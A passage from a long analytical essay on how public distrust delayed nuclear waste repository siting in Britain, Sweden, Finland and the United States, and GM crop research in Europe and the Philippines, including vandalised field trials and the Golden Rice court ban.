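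If site investigation stops, the waste stays in pools, vaults and casks at the surface. These stores have mostly worked well, so nobody can credibly estimate a death toll from the delay, although economists have tried to estimate one for reactor closures. The main losses are the cost of guarding, repairing and eventually replacing the stores, and the risk that a future government will stop looking after them.

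### Nirex and the farm near Sellafield

British protesters had been stopping test drilling for years before the best-known case. In 1981 ministers dropped a national drilling programme that had met strong local opposition. In 1987, shortly before a general election, they dropped four possible sites in eastern England for shallower burial. Nirex, the company set up by the nuclear industry to dispose of its waste, then looked for a community more likely to accept it. It chose land near Sellafield, a nuclear complex on the Cumbrian coast that already held much of the waste and employed thousands of local people.

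In 1994 Nirex applied to build an underground laboratory there, at Longlands Farm, and called it a Rock Characterisation Facility. The planning inspector's report, McDonald's *Appeal by United Kingdom Nirex Limited*, describes two shafts up to 1,020 metres deep and galleries up to 975 metres long. Nirex wanted to know whether the site could take intermediate-level waste, such as the metal casings of old fuel. Its lawyers stressed in *Closing Submissions of the Appellant* that it had not decided to propose a repository. They put Nirex's spending by March 1995 at £391 million and gave a figure of £195 million for the laboratory.

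Cumbria County Council refused permission. Its formal reasons included the loss of open countryside and harm to the nearby Lake District National Park, objections that would have applied equally to a large quarry. Nirex appealed, and McDonald heard evidence on 66 days between September 1995 and February 1996. The Independent reported that Nirex spent almost £10 million presenting its case.

By then the main argument was about geology. John Holmes, a scientist who gave evidence for Nirex, wrote in *Science Overview* that both sides agreed somebody would have to investigate underground. The objectors thought this site was too poor to be worth investigating, or that Nirex wanted to dig too soon. The timing matters because a shaft drains water from the surrounding rock, so geologists have to measure the natural flow first. Greenpeace went further and argued that the laboratory was very unlikely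 ever to reveal enough for a proper safety assessment.

Smythe's *Nuclear waste disposal in West Cumbria* quotes two principles from the inspector's report, which McDonald took from Knipe's advice. Groundwater at the site should move slowly and along long paths, and the geology should be "sufficiently uncomplicated" to measure and predict. Longlands Farm did badly on both, because rain falling on the high fells inland pushes water through the rock towards the sea, and the volcanic rock under the site is full of faults. Smythe adds that researchers at Glasgow University found that this rock was about a thousand times too permeable. Smythe co-edited the objectors' evidence, so he is a partisan source, but McDonald and Knipe were not working for either side.

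On 17 March 1997 the environment secretary, John Gummer, dismissed the appeal. He cited "scientific uncertainties" and "technical deficiencies", according to The Irish Times' *Decision to halt nuclear dump seen as major victory*. Prospect's *Nuclear dustbin blues* adds that he criticised the project's "poor design". Politics may have played some part, since the Irish government had lobbied against the plan and the prime minister called a general election the same day. But the deputy prime minister, Michael Heseltine, had resisted the refusal, and Gummer could point to a long independent report that supported refusing. Public opposition led to the inquiry into the laboratory, but the scientific doubts probably decided the outcome.

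Nirex could fairly reply that Gummer had turned down a laboratory because of uncertainties that the laboratory was meant to resolve. This would be a strong objection at a simple site, but at a complicated one, more digging may only reveal more complications, and a company that had spent nearly £600 million would have found it hard to abandon the site. Smythe notes that Nirex had planned to open a repository there in 2012. If the inspector was right about the rock, the refusal may have prevented a serious mistake.

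The long delay that followed did more harm. The government could have sent Nirex to look at simpler rock elsewhere, but no other site was ready. The Independent expected the decision to end the search "for at least a generation". In November 1997, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology's *Radioactive Waste* reported that all but low-level waste was staying in storage. The government started a new search in 2008, eleven years after the refusal, but about 80% of Britain's most hazardous waste is still at Sellafield, and nobody has begun deep drilling at a replacement site.

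Distrust may have done most of its damage in the 1980s. The protests led Nirex to look for a place that would accept the waste, and it spent most of a decade investigating rock that an independent geologist would not have ranked highly.

### How Sweden moved from police lines to volunteers

Sweden's power companies are responsible for their own nuclear waste and jointly own a company, SKB, to dispose of it. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, SKB drilled test holes at sites its geologists had chosen. Residents had little say, and many protested. At Kynnefjäll in the west, local people took turns watching the mountain from a small cabin, day and night, from 1980 until 2000. At Almunge, north of Stockholm, police removed protesters in 1985 so the drillers could work. SKB soon stopped drilling where local people opposed it.

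SKB continued its research in an underground laboratory that it built in the 1990s at Äspö, near the Oskarshamn nuclear plant, where it tested methods and materials without proposing to bury any waste. The laboratory limited the loss from the stalled search for a disposal site, because engineers could still study canisters, clay and the movement of water in similar rock.

In 1992 SKB, Sweden's nuclear waste company, asked every municipality in the country to volunteer. Volunteering committed a municipality only to a desk study of its geology, transport and economy, and it could leave afterwards. Swedish law also gave it a veto over the final repository, although the government can override this if no other suitable site exists. Municipalities could use the industry's waste fund to hire their own experts instead of relying on SKB's.

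Two thinly populated northern municipalities with no nuclear industry, Storuman and Malå, volunteered. After the studies, both held referendums on whether to let SKB continue. About 71% of voters in Storuman said no in 1995, as did about 54% in Malå in 1997. SKB kept its word and left both. This delayed its work by several years, but towns that were still deciding could now see that SKB would leave if they voted no.

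SKB then concentrated on municipalities that had nuclear plants or were near one. Tierp, a neighbour of the Forsmark plant, refused to allow drilling. Östhammar, where the plant stands, and Oskarshamn both agreed, and SKB started detailed drilling in 2002. By 2009 local support was high in both places, so SKB could choose between them on geology. It chose Forsmark because the rock there was drier and had fewer fractures at the right depth.

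Under an agreement made earlier in 2009, SKB's owners promised the two municipalities investments worth up to 2 billion kronor, with about three-quarters going to the one that did not get the repository. This split made it harder to see the money as payment for accepting danger.

Consent did not end the scientific disputes. In 2018 an environmental court advised the government to refuse permission until SKB had answered doubts about how fast the copper canisters might corrode. The radiation safety regulator was satisfied, Östhammar's council voted yes in 2020, and the government approved the repository on 27 January 2022. The court set the conditions for the work in October 2024 (World Nuclear News, *Sweden breaks ground for used fuel repository*), and SKB broke ground in January 2025. SKB expects the repository to be ready in the 2030s and to reach its full size in the 2080s (SKB, *Construction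 begins on Swedish Spent Fuel Repository*).

The first work was all above ground. SKB cannot start mining until the regulator approves its safety report, which was still under review when the American Nuclear Society's *Sweden's SKB awards early contract for repository construction* appeared in June 2025. The mining will then take just over eight years. *One of the world's first final repositories for spent nuclear fuel*, published by Vattenfall, one of SKB's owners, gives the end of the 2030s as the date of the first burial, which would be more than fifty years after the police cleared the road at Almunge.

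### Onkalo has a licence but no waste yet

Finland has come closest to finishing a repository. A 1987 law gave the host municipality a veto that the national government cannot override. In the 1990s Posiva, which Finland's two nuclear operators own jointly, compared four municipalities. Surveys found the most support in the two that already had reactors. One of them was Eurajoki, which has the Olkiluoto plant. It had earlier opposed hosting a repository, but in January 2000 its council voted in favour by 20 to 7. As part of the deal, Posiva rented an old manor house from the municipality and lent it money for a new home for the elderly.

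In 2004 Posiva began to dig Onkalo, a research tunnel that would become part of the repository if the rock proved good enough. Residents of other countries have feared that their underground laboratories would turn into repositories in this way. Eurajoki's council had already agreed to the repository, so nobody needed to present the tunnel as only an experiment.

The Finnish ministry asked the nuclear regulator, STUK, for its opinion on Posiva's operating licence by the end of 2023. But STUK found uncertainties in the safety case whose long-term effects still needed analysis, according to World Nuclear News' *Further delay in Finnish repository licence review*. It gave its approval in August 2026, after the regulator and its outside experts had spent more than 250 person-years on the project since 2000, according to Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent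 nuclear fuel repository* (2026). Later that month Posiva drilled the first hole meant for a canister of spent fuel, 8.4 metres deep, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Posiva begins drilling disposal holes at Finland's Onkalo repository* (2026).

In October, the government granted the first licence of its kind in the world. It covers up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium in about 3,300 canisters, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). Posiva still has to complete its tests and pass a final inspection by STUK before it can bury any fuel, and it has not given a date. It expects to continue burying fuel until the 2120s.

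### Yucca Mountain

The United States tried the opposite approach. A 1982 law required the Department of Energy to compare several possible repository sites. The process was slow and provoked opposition in every state on the list, so in 1987 Congress told the department to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada, a state with no nuclear power stations and few votes in Congress. Nevadans also had reason to doubt official assurances, because in the 1950s the government had told families living downwind of its atomic bomb tests there that they were in no danger. The governor vetoed the repository in 2002, and Congress overrode him within months.

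Overriding local opposition did get the research done. In the 1990s engineers bored a tunnel about eight kilometres long through the mountain and ran the kinds of tests Nirex had wanted to run in Cumbria. One of the awkward results came from a team that found traces of chlorine from the bomb tests deep in the rock, which suggested that some rainwater had got down there within about fifty years. Other scientists could not reproduce the finding, but without the tunnel no one would have known to look for it.

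Nevada kept fighting in the courts and in Congress, where one of its senators, Harry Reid, became majority leader in 2007. The Obama administration moved to withdraw the licence application in 2010. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission later concluded that the design met most of the safety requirements, although the department lacked the necessary land and water rights. The commission never held the full hearing that would have tested their conclusion against Nevada's objections, so it remains unclear whether the site was safe enough.

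Nevada eventually blocked the Yucca Mountain site, after the government had spent nearly $15 billion on it, according to *Yucca Mountain Is Dead. Except It Isn’t* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026). The wider costs are still rising. *Nuclear Waste Storage Sites In The United States* (Larson, 2026), a Congressional Research Service analysis, counts 80 sites that store waste, 26 of which no longer have a working reactor to help pay for it. The government had promised to start collecting the fuel in 1998, and courts have made it pay $12.2 billion for failing to do so. In August 2026 Nevada's senators proposed a permanent ban on using the mountain, which fits the Trump administration's own plans, according to *Nevada senators re-up Yucca Mountain repeal* (Portuondo, 2026).

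### Britain asks for volunteers twice

Consent-based siting means choosing a place only among communities that volunteer and can withdraw. Britain adopted it in 2008, after an official committee recommended it. Two Cumbrian boroughs, Copeland and Allerdale, came forward, along with the county council. In January 2013 both boroughs voted to continue, but the county council voted to stop, which ended the process because the rules required agreement at both levels. Copeland contained the Sellafield nuclear site and many of its workers, while the county council also answered to farmers and hotel owners around the Lake District. A government that uses this approach therefore has to define the community before asking for its consent.

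A second attempt began in 2018 and drew interest from five areas, three of which have dropped out. nuclear-news' *Special investigation* (2026) attributes this to community pushback, which fits two of them. In Holderness, on the Yorkshire coast, the council withdrew within weeks of the announcement. Lincolnshire's council withdrew in 2025, after the developer moved its preferred site from an old gas terminal to open farmland. In Allerdale, however, the developer pulled out in 2023 because there was too little suitable rock.

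Only Mid Copeland and South Copeland, both in west Cumbria, remain, and officials are now looking mainly at rock beneath the seabed. The developer, Nuclear Waste Services, told ministers in May 2026 which area or areas it wanted to investigate further. Ministers had not announced a decision by late November, according to *What next for UK's nuclear waste disposal plans?* (Cooper, 2026). A local councillor who had expected an answer before the summer told Cooper he was "frightened this community is going to get frustrated and walk away". The repository could cost £20 billion to £53 billion and open in the 2050s at the earliest.

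Opposition is growing as well. Cavanagh (2026) reported in *Cumbrian environmental groups quit GDF nuclear waste talks* that environmental groups left the South Copeland partnership in July. But in the autumn of 2026 the delay came from the government in London. If west Cumbria does withdraw, it will be hard to say how much of the failure was due to distrust of nuclear waste and how much to the government keeping volunteer communities waiting.

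### American states apply for the waste

American volunteer schemes have a poor record too. From 1990 to 1995 a federal negotiator offered grants to states, counties and tribes that would consider storing waste, and found no host. One tribe that had shown interest, the Skull Valley Band of Goshute in Utah, later made its own deal with a group of power companies to store their waste. Federal regulators licensed the storage site in 2006, but Utah's politicians fought it and the companies never built it.

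Twenty years later, Utah is asking to host nuclear waste. In 2026 the Department of Energy invited states to host Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses, which would combine waste facilities with fuel factories and perhaps reactors or data centres. It received 28 applications from 26 states and signed preliminary agreements with five states in July, according to the department's *Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses Contenders Announced* (2026). The department says one campus could bring up to $50 billion of investment and nearly 25,000 jobs. In return, the five states agreed to accept waste from around the country, according to the Associated Press's *Utah is a finalist for Energy Department nuclear campus, including waste storage* (2026).

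In December the Department of Energy chose Utah, Tennessee and Oklahoma to start drafting host agreements (Patel, 2026, *DOE Advances Utah, Tennessee, and Oklahoma to Host-Agreement Talks*). Idaho, which has worked with reactors for more than seventy years, was not chosen (Erblat and Merzbach, 2026, *Utah, Oklahoma, Tennessee chosen to host new nuclear campus*).

This is far more interest than any earlier American scheme attracted, but it's too early to call it consent. The July agreements are with state governments, and a governor who is enthusiastic now may not be once a particular county is chosen. Nobody yet knows whether a host could withdraw, because the hosting agreements do not exist. The offer also combines the waste with jobs that many states would want anyway, so a state may be volunteering for the factories and hoping that the repository goes elsewhere.

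### Why some places said yes

Siting efforts that succeeded differ from those that failed in several ways besides the veto, although supporters of consent-based siting often cite Finland and Sweden as proof that a veto works.

| Place | Could local or state government refuse? | Nuclear jobs there already? | What investigators found in the rock | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olkiluoto, Finland | Yes | Yes | Regulator satisfied | Has a licence, awaits inspection |
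| Forsmark, Sweden | Yes, with a narrow override | Yes | Drier than the other finalist | Work has started |
| Storuman and Malå, Sweden | Yes | No | Desk studies only | Voters refused |
| Longlands Farm, England | Yes, but a minister could overrule it | Yes | Inspector had serious doubts | Minister refused the laboratory |
| Lincolnshire, England | Yes | No | No deep drilling | Council withdrew |
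| Yucca Mountain, United States | No, Congress overrode it | Bomb tests nearby | Federal staff mostly satisfied, Nevada disagreed | Unfinished and abandoned |

Existing nuclear jobs fit the pattern of acceptance best. Both places that accepted a repository had hosted reactors for decades, and Östhammar had also stored less dangerous waste in a vault since the 1980s. Familiarity may have reassured residents, or they may have wanted to protect their employers. People who hated nuclear power may also never have moved there. But nuclear jobs were not enough in Cumbria, where the county refused a repository in 2013 despite having the Sellafield nuclear site.

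Money explains less, since the sums in Eurajoki were small and most of the Swedish money went to the municipality that lost. Offering payment can even reduce support. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked people in Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village that was a candidate for a repository, whether they would accept it. About 51% said yes, but only about 25% did when the researchers added that residents would receive yearly compensation. People may have taken the offer as a sign of danger, or felt that it turned a civic duty into a sale. This was one survey in one area, however, and the American states seem willing to discuss payment.

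A veto probably helps, because a town that can withdraw later risks less by allowing test drilling now. This would fit Slovic's finding that students' trust rose when local people could shut a plant down. But Storuman and Malå had the same right as Östhammar and used it to say no. A veto can make investigation acceptable to a town already open to the idea, but it does little to persuade other towns.

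The effect of trust in the regulator is harder to judge. Finns generally trust their public authorities, and STUK showed its independence by holding up the licence for more than two years, but nobody can say how Eurajoki would have voted with a weaker regulator. A country whose people trust officials may also be more willing both to grant a veto and to accept the waste, which would make the effects of trust and the veto hard to separate.

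Finland and Sweden have a geological advantage that policy cannot reproduce. Much of both countries sits on old, stable, hard rock, so a company can lose several volunteers and still find a suitable site among the rest. Where good rock is scarcer, insisting on consent could lead to choosing a poor site because the town is willing. Nirex had already made a similar mistake when it chose Sellafield, and Britain's only remaining volunteers are in the same part of Cumbria. The rock under the seabed there is different from the volcanic rock at Longlands Farm, but only drilling can show whether it is better.

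Four countries are too few to show how much each of these factors matters. Five explanations that can each be present or absent make 32 possible combinations, most of which have never occurred. But the cases do disprove some sweeping claims. Local refusal is not inevitable, because communities sometimes agree to host the most dangerous nuclear waste. Overriding communities is not reliably faster, either. Finland gave communities a veto in 1987, the same year that Congress chose Yucca Mountain, and only Finland has a repository with a licence to operate.

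The American talks may soon provide better evidence. Oklahoma has no nuclear power station, so if one of its counties accepts a repository while holding a real right to withdraw, it will be much harder to argue that only nuclear towns accept them.

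## Genetically modified crops: destroyed field trials and Golden Rice

People who opposed nuclear waste mostly stopped test drilling through councils, inquiries and courts. Opponents of genetically modified (GM) crops have also used a simpler method, pulling up the plants in the field. A crop is genetically modified if scientists have changed its DNA directly, often by adding a gene from another species. Farmers in the Americas have grown GM maize, soya and cotton since the 1990s, but most European farmers grow none.

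Activists in Europe destroyed experiments meant to test whether GM crops were safe. In Asia, opponents fought Golden Rice, which scientists designed to prevent blindness and death in children who get too little vitamin A. Supporters of Golden Rice blame the opponents for more than a million lost years of life, but early versions of the rice also had faults unrelated to the protests.

### What a field trial measures

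A field trial tests how a crop behaves outdoors. To measure gene flow, the spread of the added gene to other plants, researchers grow ordinary plants at set distances around a block of the GM crop. They collect seed from the ordinary plants and test it for the gene. The results help regulators decide how far apart farmers should keep their fields. To look for effects on wildlife, researchers count insects and weeds in the GM plots and in matching plots of the unmodified crop. They measure yield at several sites over several seasons, because a variety that does well in a wet year may fail in a dry one.

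A greenhouse has no wind, few insects and a steady supply of water, so results there can differ greatly from those in a field. Rothamsted Research, a publicly funded institute north of London, engineered a wheat that gives off the smell aphids release when attacked. In the laboratory, the smell repelled aphids and attracted wasps that prey on them, as a scientist involved in the work recalls in *How to eat an idea* (2025). In the field, the GM wheat had as many aphids as ordinary wheat. The researchers suspected that aphids stop reacting to the smell when it is constant.

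*Transgene × Environment Interactions in Genetically Modified Wheat* (Zeller et al., 2010) describes Swiss tests of wheat modified to resist mildew. In a greenhouse without fungicide, the wheat yielded up to twice as much as unmodified wheat. But outdoors, two of the four GM lines yielded up to 56% less than their controls and caught far more ergot, a poisonous fungus. Approving the wheat based on the greenhouse results would have been a mistake.

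Field trials also carry the risk that experimental crops will get into the food supply. In 2006, an experimental rice that a company had tested in the United States until 2001 but never sold turned up in ordinary American rice. Nobody showed that it had harmed anyone's health, but exporters lost customers in Europe and Japan. Bayer, which had bought the company, later agreed to pay farmers up to $750 million.

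### Attacks on public research

Marcel Kuntz, a plant biologist at the French national research agency CNRS, compiled a list of attacks on GM research by universities and government institutes. By July 2010 it contained more than 70 incidents in Germany, Britain, France and Switzerland, mostly against field tests of safety, according to *GM Research Vandalized in Europe* (2010) by ISAAA, an organisation that promotes GM crops. Kuntz's 2012 paper, *Destruction of public and governmental experiments of GMO in Europe*, put the count at about 80. The list excludes attacks on companies' trials, may miss unreported attacks, and does not give the share of trials that activists attacked.

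*The more favorable attitude of the citizens toward GMOs* counts 2,555 notifications of GM field trials in the EU from 1991 to 2018. As a rough comparison, eighty attacks would be about 3% of that number, although the share must be higher for public research, because companies ran many of the trials. There were about 150 notifications a year up to 2001 and about 50 a year afterwards. The paper treats vandalism as one of several causes of the decline. The EU was approving almost no GM crops, so companies had little reason to test crops for that market, and trials would probably have declined even without the attacks.

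The Swiss wheat trial was a study of the risks of GM crops. In 2005, Swiss voters had approved a moratorium on commercial GM crops that exempted research, and the government then funded a national programme on the benefits and risks of GM plants. As part of that programme, scientists near Zurich were measuring gene flow and the wheat's effects on insects and soil life. In June 2008, about 35 masked activists who opposed growing any GM plants outdoors, even for research, broke in and destroyed some of the wheat.

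Bernauer and colleagues (2011) calculated the cost of protecting the Swiss trials in *Government regulation and public opposition create high additional costs for field trials*. For every euro spent on the research, another 78 cents went on security, 31 cents on biosafety and 17 cents on official oversight. Switzerland later set up a permanent guarded site, with a planned budget of €600,000 a year, so that research teams would not have to pay for their own fences. Rothamsted's aphid experiment cost £732,000. After activists announced that they would "decontaminate" the field in 2012, fencing and other security cost about £2.2 million, three times as much as the research. A small university group probably couldn't afford that, though a large institute might.

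Consulting opponents does not always protect a field trial. In Colmar, in eastern France, government scientists were testing whether vines with GM roots could resist a virus, and how the vines affected the soil and the virus itself. They had let a local committee that included opponents of GM crops help shape the research. Someone destroyed the vines in 2009 anyway. The scientists restarted the trial, but in August 2010 a group of 65 activists, only one of them a winegrower, ended it by uprooting the vines, according to *“Interactive Technology Assessment” and Beyond* (2010).

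Many of the attackers knew that they were destroying research, but they thought that pollen from a trial could contaminate nearby crops. They also expected testing to lead to the use they feared, as did the people who refused test drilling for nuclear waste and those who opposed small outdoor tests of solar geoengineering. That expectation assumes that the results will favour the developer, but the results of the wheat trials in Switzerland and at Rothamsted did not.

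The attacks have continued. *The history of GM crops in Italy* describes a de facto ban on field tests that lasted two decades. After Italy allowed tests again, University of Milan researchers planted a gene-edited rice that might resist disease. Vandals destroyed it a few weeks later, in June 2024.

### Britain's Farm Scale Evaluations

Britain ran the largest test of how GM crops affect wildlife, the Farm Scale Evaluations, and the results helped the critics. In 1998 English Nature, which advised the government on wildlife, asked it to delay commercial planting of crops that tolerate weedkiller. The industry agreed not to sell them while scientists ran the evaluations, so public opposition was part of the reason the research happened.

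Scientists recruited about 60 fields for each of three spring-sown crops: beet, maize and oilseed rape. Farmers sowed half of each field with a GM variety and the other half with a conventional one, and sprayed each half as a commercial grower would. For up to three years, researchers counted weeds, seeds, insects and other small animals in both halves. The comparison was fair because the two halves of a field had almost the same soil, weather and history.

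They published the results in October 2003. The GM halves of the beet and rape fields had fewer weeds and weed seeds, and fewer bees and butterflies. The added genes allowed farmers to spray a powerful weedkiller over the growing crop, which killed plants that insects and birds feed on. The genes themselves did not poison anything. The GM maize halves had more weeds and more of some insects than the conventional halves. But the conventional maize farmers had mostly used atrazine, a harsh weedkiller that the EU was about to withdraw, which made the GM maize look better by comparison. A later analysis found that the GM maize's advantage would shrink without atrazine but not disappear.

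In March 2004 the government said it would oppose growing the GM beet and rape the way farmers had managed them in the trials. It accepted the maize with conditions, but Bayer withdrew the crop a few weeks later, saying the conditions made it uneconomic.

Activists had tried to stop some of this research. In July 1999 Greenpeace volunteers led by Lord Melchett, the head of its British branch, cut down GM maize at one of the first trial farms, in Norfolk. A jury later acquitted them of criminal damage. The evaluations survived other attacks because the scientists had enough fields to lose a few. If activists had destroyed most of them, conservationists would have lost their best evidence against GM beet and rape.

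The evaluations tested only one trait, weedkiller tolerance, and did not look at human health. A beet that tolerated the same weedkiller through ordinary breeding could have done the same damage, so the results suggest that regulators should consider how farmers will use a crop as well as how scientists made it.

### How Golden Rice works

Rice plants make beta-carotene, the orange pigment in carrots, in their leaves but not in the white part of the grain. The body turns beta-carotene into vitamin A, so poor families who eat little besides rice may not get enough of the vitamin. A severe lack of vitamin A can blind a child, and it makes infections such as measles more likely to kill.

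In 2000 a team led by Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer reported that they had engineered rice to produce beta-carotene in the grain. Rice grains already contain the raw material, a molecule called geranylgeranyl diphosphate. An enzyme from daffodils joins two of these molecules to make colourless phytoene. A bacterial enzyme converts phytoene into lycopene, the red pigment in tomatoes. Another enzyme closes the ends of the lycopene molecule into rings, making beta-carotene, which turns the grain yellow.

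The first version of Golden Rice contained at most 1.6 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram of rice, too little to do much good. In 2005, scientists at the company Syngenta replaced the daffodil gene with one from maize and raised the level to as much as 37 micrograms. Breeders still had to cross this laboratory plant with varieties that Asian farmers wanted to grow, then repeatedly cross the offspring with those same varieties until little remained of the original plant except the new genes.

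In 2014 the International Rice Research Institute (IRRI), a public institute in the Philippines, reported that GR2-R, the version breeders had first chosen, yielded less than local varieties in field trials. Indian scientists later found why it did badly in one of India's most popular varieties. The new DNA had landed inside a gene that helps control growth, and the plants were short and pale. IRRI moved to another version, GR2E, and had to repeat much of the breeding.

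### Who delayed it?

In August 2013, protesters uprooted a trial plot of about 1,000 square metres at Pili, Camarines Sur, while IRRI and its Philippine partners were still testing GR2-R. GRAIN, a group that campaigns for small farmers, says more than 400 people took part and presents the attack as the people's rejection of the rice. Supporters of Golden Rice often cite the attack as proof that activists kept the rice from hungry children.

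The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover disagreed, arguing in *Disembedding grain* (2016) that opponents had done little to delay Golden Rice, because it wasn't ready. The attack ruined one of several plots, while the low yields affected the whole programme. Farmers would not grow a rice that produced less food, even with a permit. Stone and Glover also thought that supporters had treated rice as if a trait could move easily from a laboratory to any farm, when farmers choose varieties to suit their land and cooking.

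Potrykus blamed regulation instead. Regulators assess each GM "event", or insertion of new DNA, as if it were a new product. Compiling the safety data for one event is so expensive that developers pick one early and do years of work on it. If it turns out to have a hidden fault, as GR2-R did, they have to start again with another. Strict rules also made early field trials hard to arrange, and Golden Rice was first grown outdoors in Louisiana in 2004, far from the farmers it was meant for. If breeders had been able to plant many events in Asian fields from the start, they might have found the fault years earlier.

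Both accounts can be partly right. The yield problem was real, and rules that public distrust had helped to tighten probably slowed efforts to find and fix it. But breeding takes years under any rules, and nobody knows how much time looser ones would have saved.

### The estimate for India

The best-known estimate of the loss comes from *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, by the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman (2014). They started from the fact that India had not approved Golden Rice, although they believed it had been available since the early 2000s.

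In the economists' model, approval is a decision that a government can postpone but cannot easily reverse. A government that expects to learn more will wait unless the benefits of approval exceed the costs by a wide enough margin. The economists estimated the health benefits of Golden Rice in India and calculated that, for waiting to make sense, the government must have thought the costs were at least $199 million a year. These costs need not be real and include any political trouble that officials expected, so the economists used the figure to measure the power of the opposition. They put the harm from a decade of delay at about 1.4 million life years, which includes years lived with blindness or illness as well as years lost to early death.

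The nutritional side of the estimate, 140,000 life years annually, is fairly cautious. Stein, Sachdev and Qaim (2006), in *Potential impact and cost-effectiveness of Golden Rice*, had estimated that the rice could save about 200,000 life years annually in India under pessimistic assumptions and nearly 1.4 million under optimistic ones.

The dates are much weaker evidence that opposition caused the delay. The 2000 version had too little beta-carotene, the better version did not exist until 2005, and breeders then spent years on a genetic insertion that stunted the plants. Nobody had a finished Indian variety for the government to approve. The model works backwards from the delay, whatever caused it, so it would give the same $199 million if Indian activists had done nothing and the breeders had been slow.

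The table keeps the average of 140,000 life years a year and changes only the date when an Indian variety could have reached farmers. The second date is a guess that allows four years of breeding after the 2005 version.

| Earliest date for a usable Indian variety | Years of avoidable delay by 2012 | Life years lost |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2002, close to what Wesseler and Zilberman assumed | 10 | 1.4 million |
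| 2009 | 3 | 420,000 |
| After 2012, as Stone and Glover's account suggests | 0 | 0 |

Other measures could also reduce the loss. In the Philippines, the share of young children with vitamin A deficiency fell from about 40% in 2003 to about 15% in 2008 without Golden Rice, while health workers gave out vitamin capsules and food companies added vitamin A to some products. As deficiency falls, there is less for Golden Rice to prevent. However, capsules have to reach each child every few months, whereas farmers can replant the rice.

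### Approval and a court ban in the Philippines

GR2E was ready by the late 2010s, so the effect of opposition is easier to see after that. The Philippine Rice Research Institute (PhilRice) applied for a field trial in 2017 and received a permit in 2019. Food regulators in Australia and New Zealand, Canada and the United States had found the rice safe to eat in 2018. In July 2021 the Philippines became the first country to let farmers grow it commercially.

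Opponents had sent the regulator letters and petitions throughout this process. In October 2022, Greenpeace, the farmers' network MASIPAG and others asked the Philippine Supreme Court to stop both Golden Rice and Bt eggplant, which contains a bacterial protein that kills a common pest. The court passed the case to the Court of Appeals, which ruled against both crops on 17 April 2024.

The court relied on the precautionary principle, the rule that protective measures should not wait for full proof of harm, and did not find that either crop was dangerous. It said that scientists disagreed about the risks and that the permits for growing the crops never expired. Officials admitted during the hearings that they did no independent monitoring. The court also found that the committee that assessed the Golden Rice trial in Isabela province had no local elected official when PhilRice applied, although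 the rules required one. One member was in fact an elected village councillor at the time, but the application listed her as president of a rural club. PhilRice added an official in 2019, two months after receiving the permit, which the judges ruled was too late.

The missing official is a technicality, but the lack of monitoring is a good reason for distrust, because a regulator that approves a crop indefinitely and never checks the fields is asking people to rely on the developer. People also had reason to be wary of Golden Rice research. In 2008, scientists fed the rice to children in Hunan, China, without properly telling their parents that it was genetically modified, and a journal retracted the resulting study in 2015.

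The court's order went well beyond correcting these faults. It revoked the Golden Rice permit and barred work on both crops until the agencies submitted "proof of safety", a requirement that reflects a stronger form of the precautionary principle. It also blocked new applications for every other GM organism, including for laboratory work and field tests, until the government set up proper monitoring. Greenpeace welcomed the ruling as, in effect, a moratorium. The order had no exemption for research, so it stopped the kind of work that could have supplied the proof the judges wanted.

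In an earlier case, the Court of Appeals ordered an end to field trials of Bt eggplant in 2013, and the Supreme Court upheld the order in 2015. The Supreme Court reversed itself in 2016, mainly because the trials were already over, and said that a ruling on their merits would needlessly hold back further research. The university used the results from those trials to apply for its later permits.

The Court of Appeals modified its Golden Rice ruling in August 2024 but kept the ban on growing the rice. According to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025), the ban was still in force in December 2025 while the Supreme Court reviewed it, and government projects to distribute the rice had stopped. Philippine farmers were meanwhile growing GM maize on 741,000 hectares. The maize survived because companies back it and buyers want it for animal feed,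 whereas opponents stopped Golden Rice, which public institutes had developed for poor children.

The ruling did not end all work on GM rice. In April 2026 regulators approved HIZ039, a rice with extra iron and zinc, according to ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026). MASIPAG called for an immediate suspension. It argued in Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026) that malnutrition comes from poverty and low wages, and that GM seeds would leave farmers dependent on corporations. The objection about corporations is weaker here than for most GM crops, because two public bodies, PhilRice and IRRI, developed this rice. Better safety data would not answer the objection about poverty, which is about priorities.

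The industry's response may make distrust worse. In September 2025, while the Supreme Court was reviewing the Golden Rice case, ISAAA and the seed company Bayer held a workshop for judges and officials, where participants called for applying the precautionary principle less strictly. A second workshop in 2026, with an industry association, took members of the judiciary to a seed factory. Judges need to understand the science, but these workshops are unlikely to reassure people who already suspect that companies influence the courts.

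### What the bans have cost so far

Nobody has measured whether a community that eats Golden Rice has less vitamin A deficiency. Seed Today's *Court of Appeals in the Philippines pauses commercial use of GM-modified crop* says the rice could double the vitamin A intake of children in the poorest 40% of households, but this is a forecast. Opponents told Philippine officials that the beta-carotene breaks down in storage. A study of families who grow, store and eat the rice could settle both points, but the court's ruling makes such a study almost impossible in the Philippines.

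The evidence for Bt eggplant is better because Bangladesh allowed it, and farmers there started growing it in 2014. In *The Impacts of GM Foods*, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) described their randomised trial with about 1,200 farmers, some of whom received Bt eggplant and some an ordinary variety. The Bt farmers' yields were about 50% higher, they used less pesticide, and fewer of them had symptoms of pesticide poisoning. Philippine farmers grow eggplant in different conditions, but the same pest attacks it, so they have probably missed similar benefits. Their loss is much better documented than the deaths that supporters attribute to the delay of Golden Rice.

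Bangladesh has moved more slowly on Golden Rice. Its rice institute applied in 2017 to release a local version, and more than seven years later the environment ministry had still not approved it. The government had already accepted one GM food crop, so it evidently wasn't opposed to all of them. Officials may have feared protests over the country's staple food, or doubted that the benefits were worth the trouble.

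### Europe stops approving GM crops

In March 1996, after years of telling the public that beef was safe, British ministers announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from it. The first big shipments of American GM soya reached Europe later that year. The disease had no scientific connection to the soya, but the same kinds of officials were now vouching for the soya.

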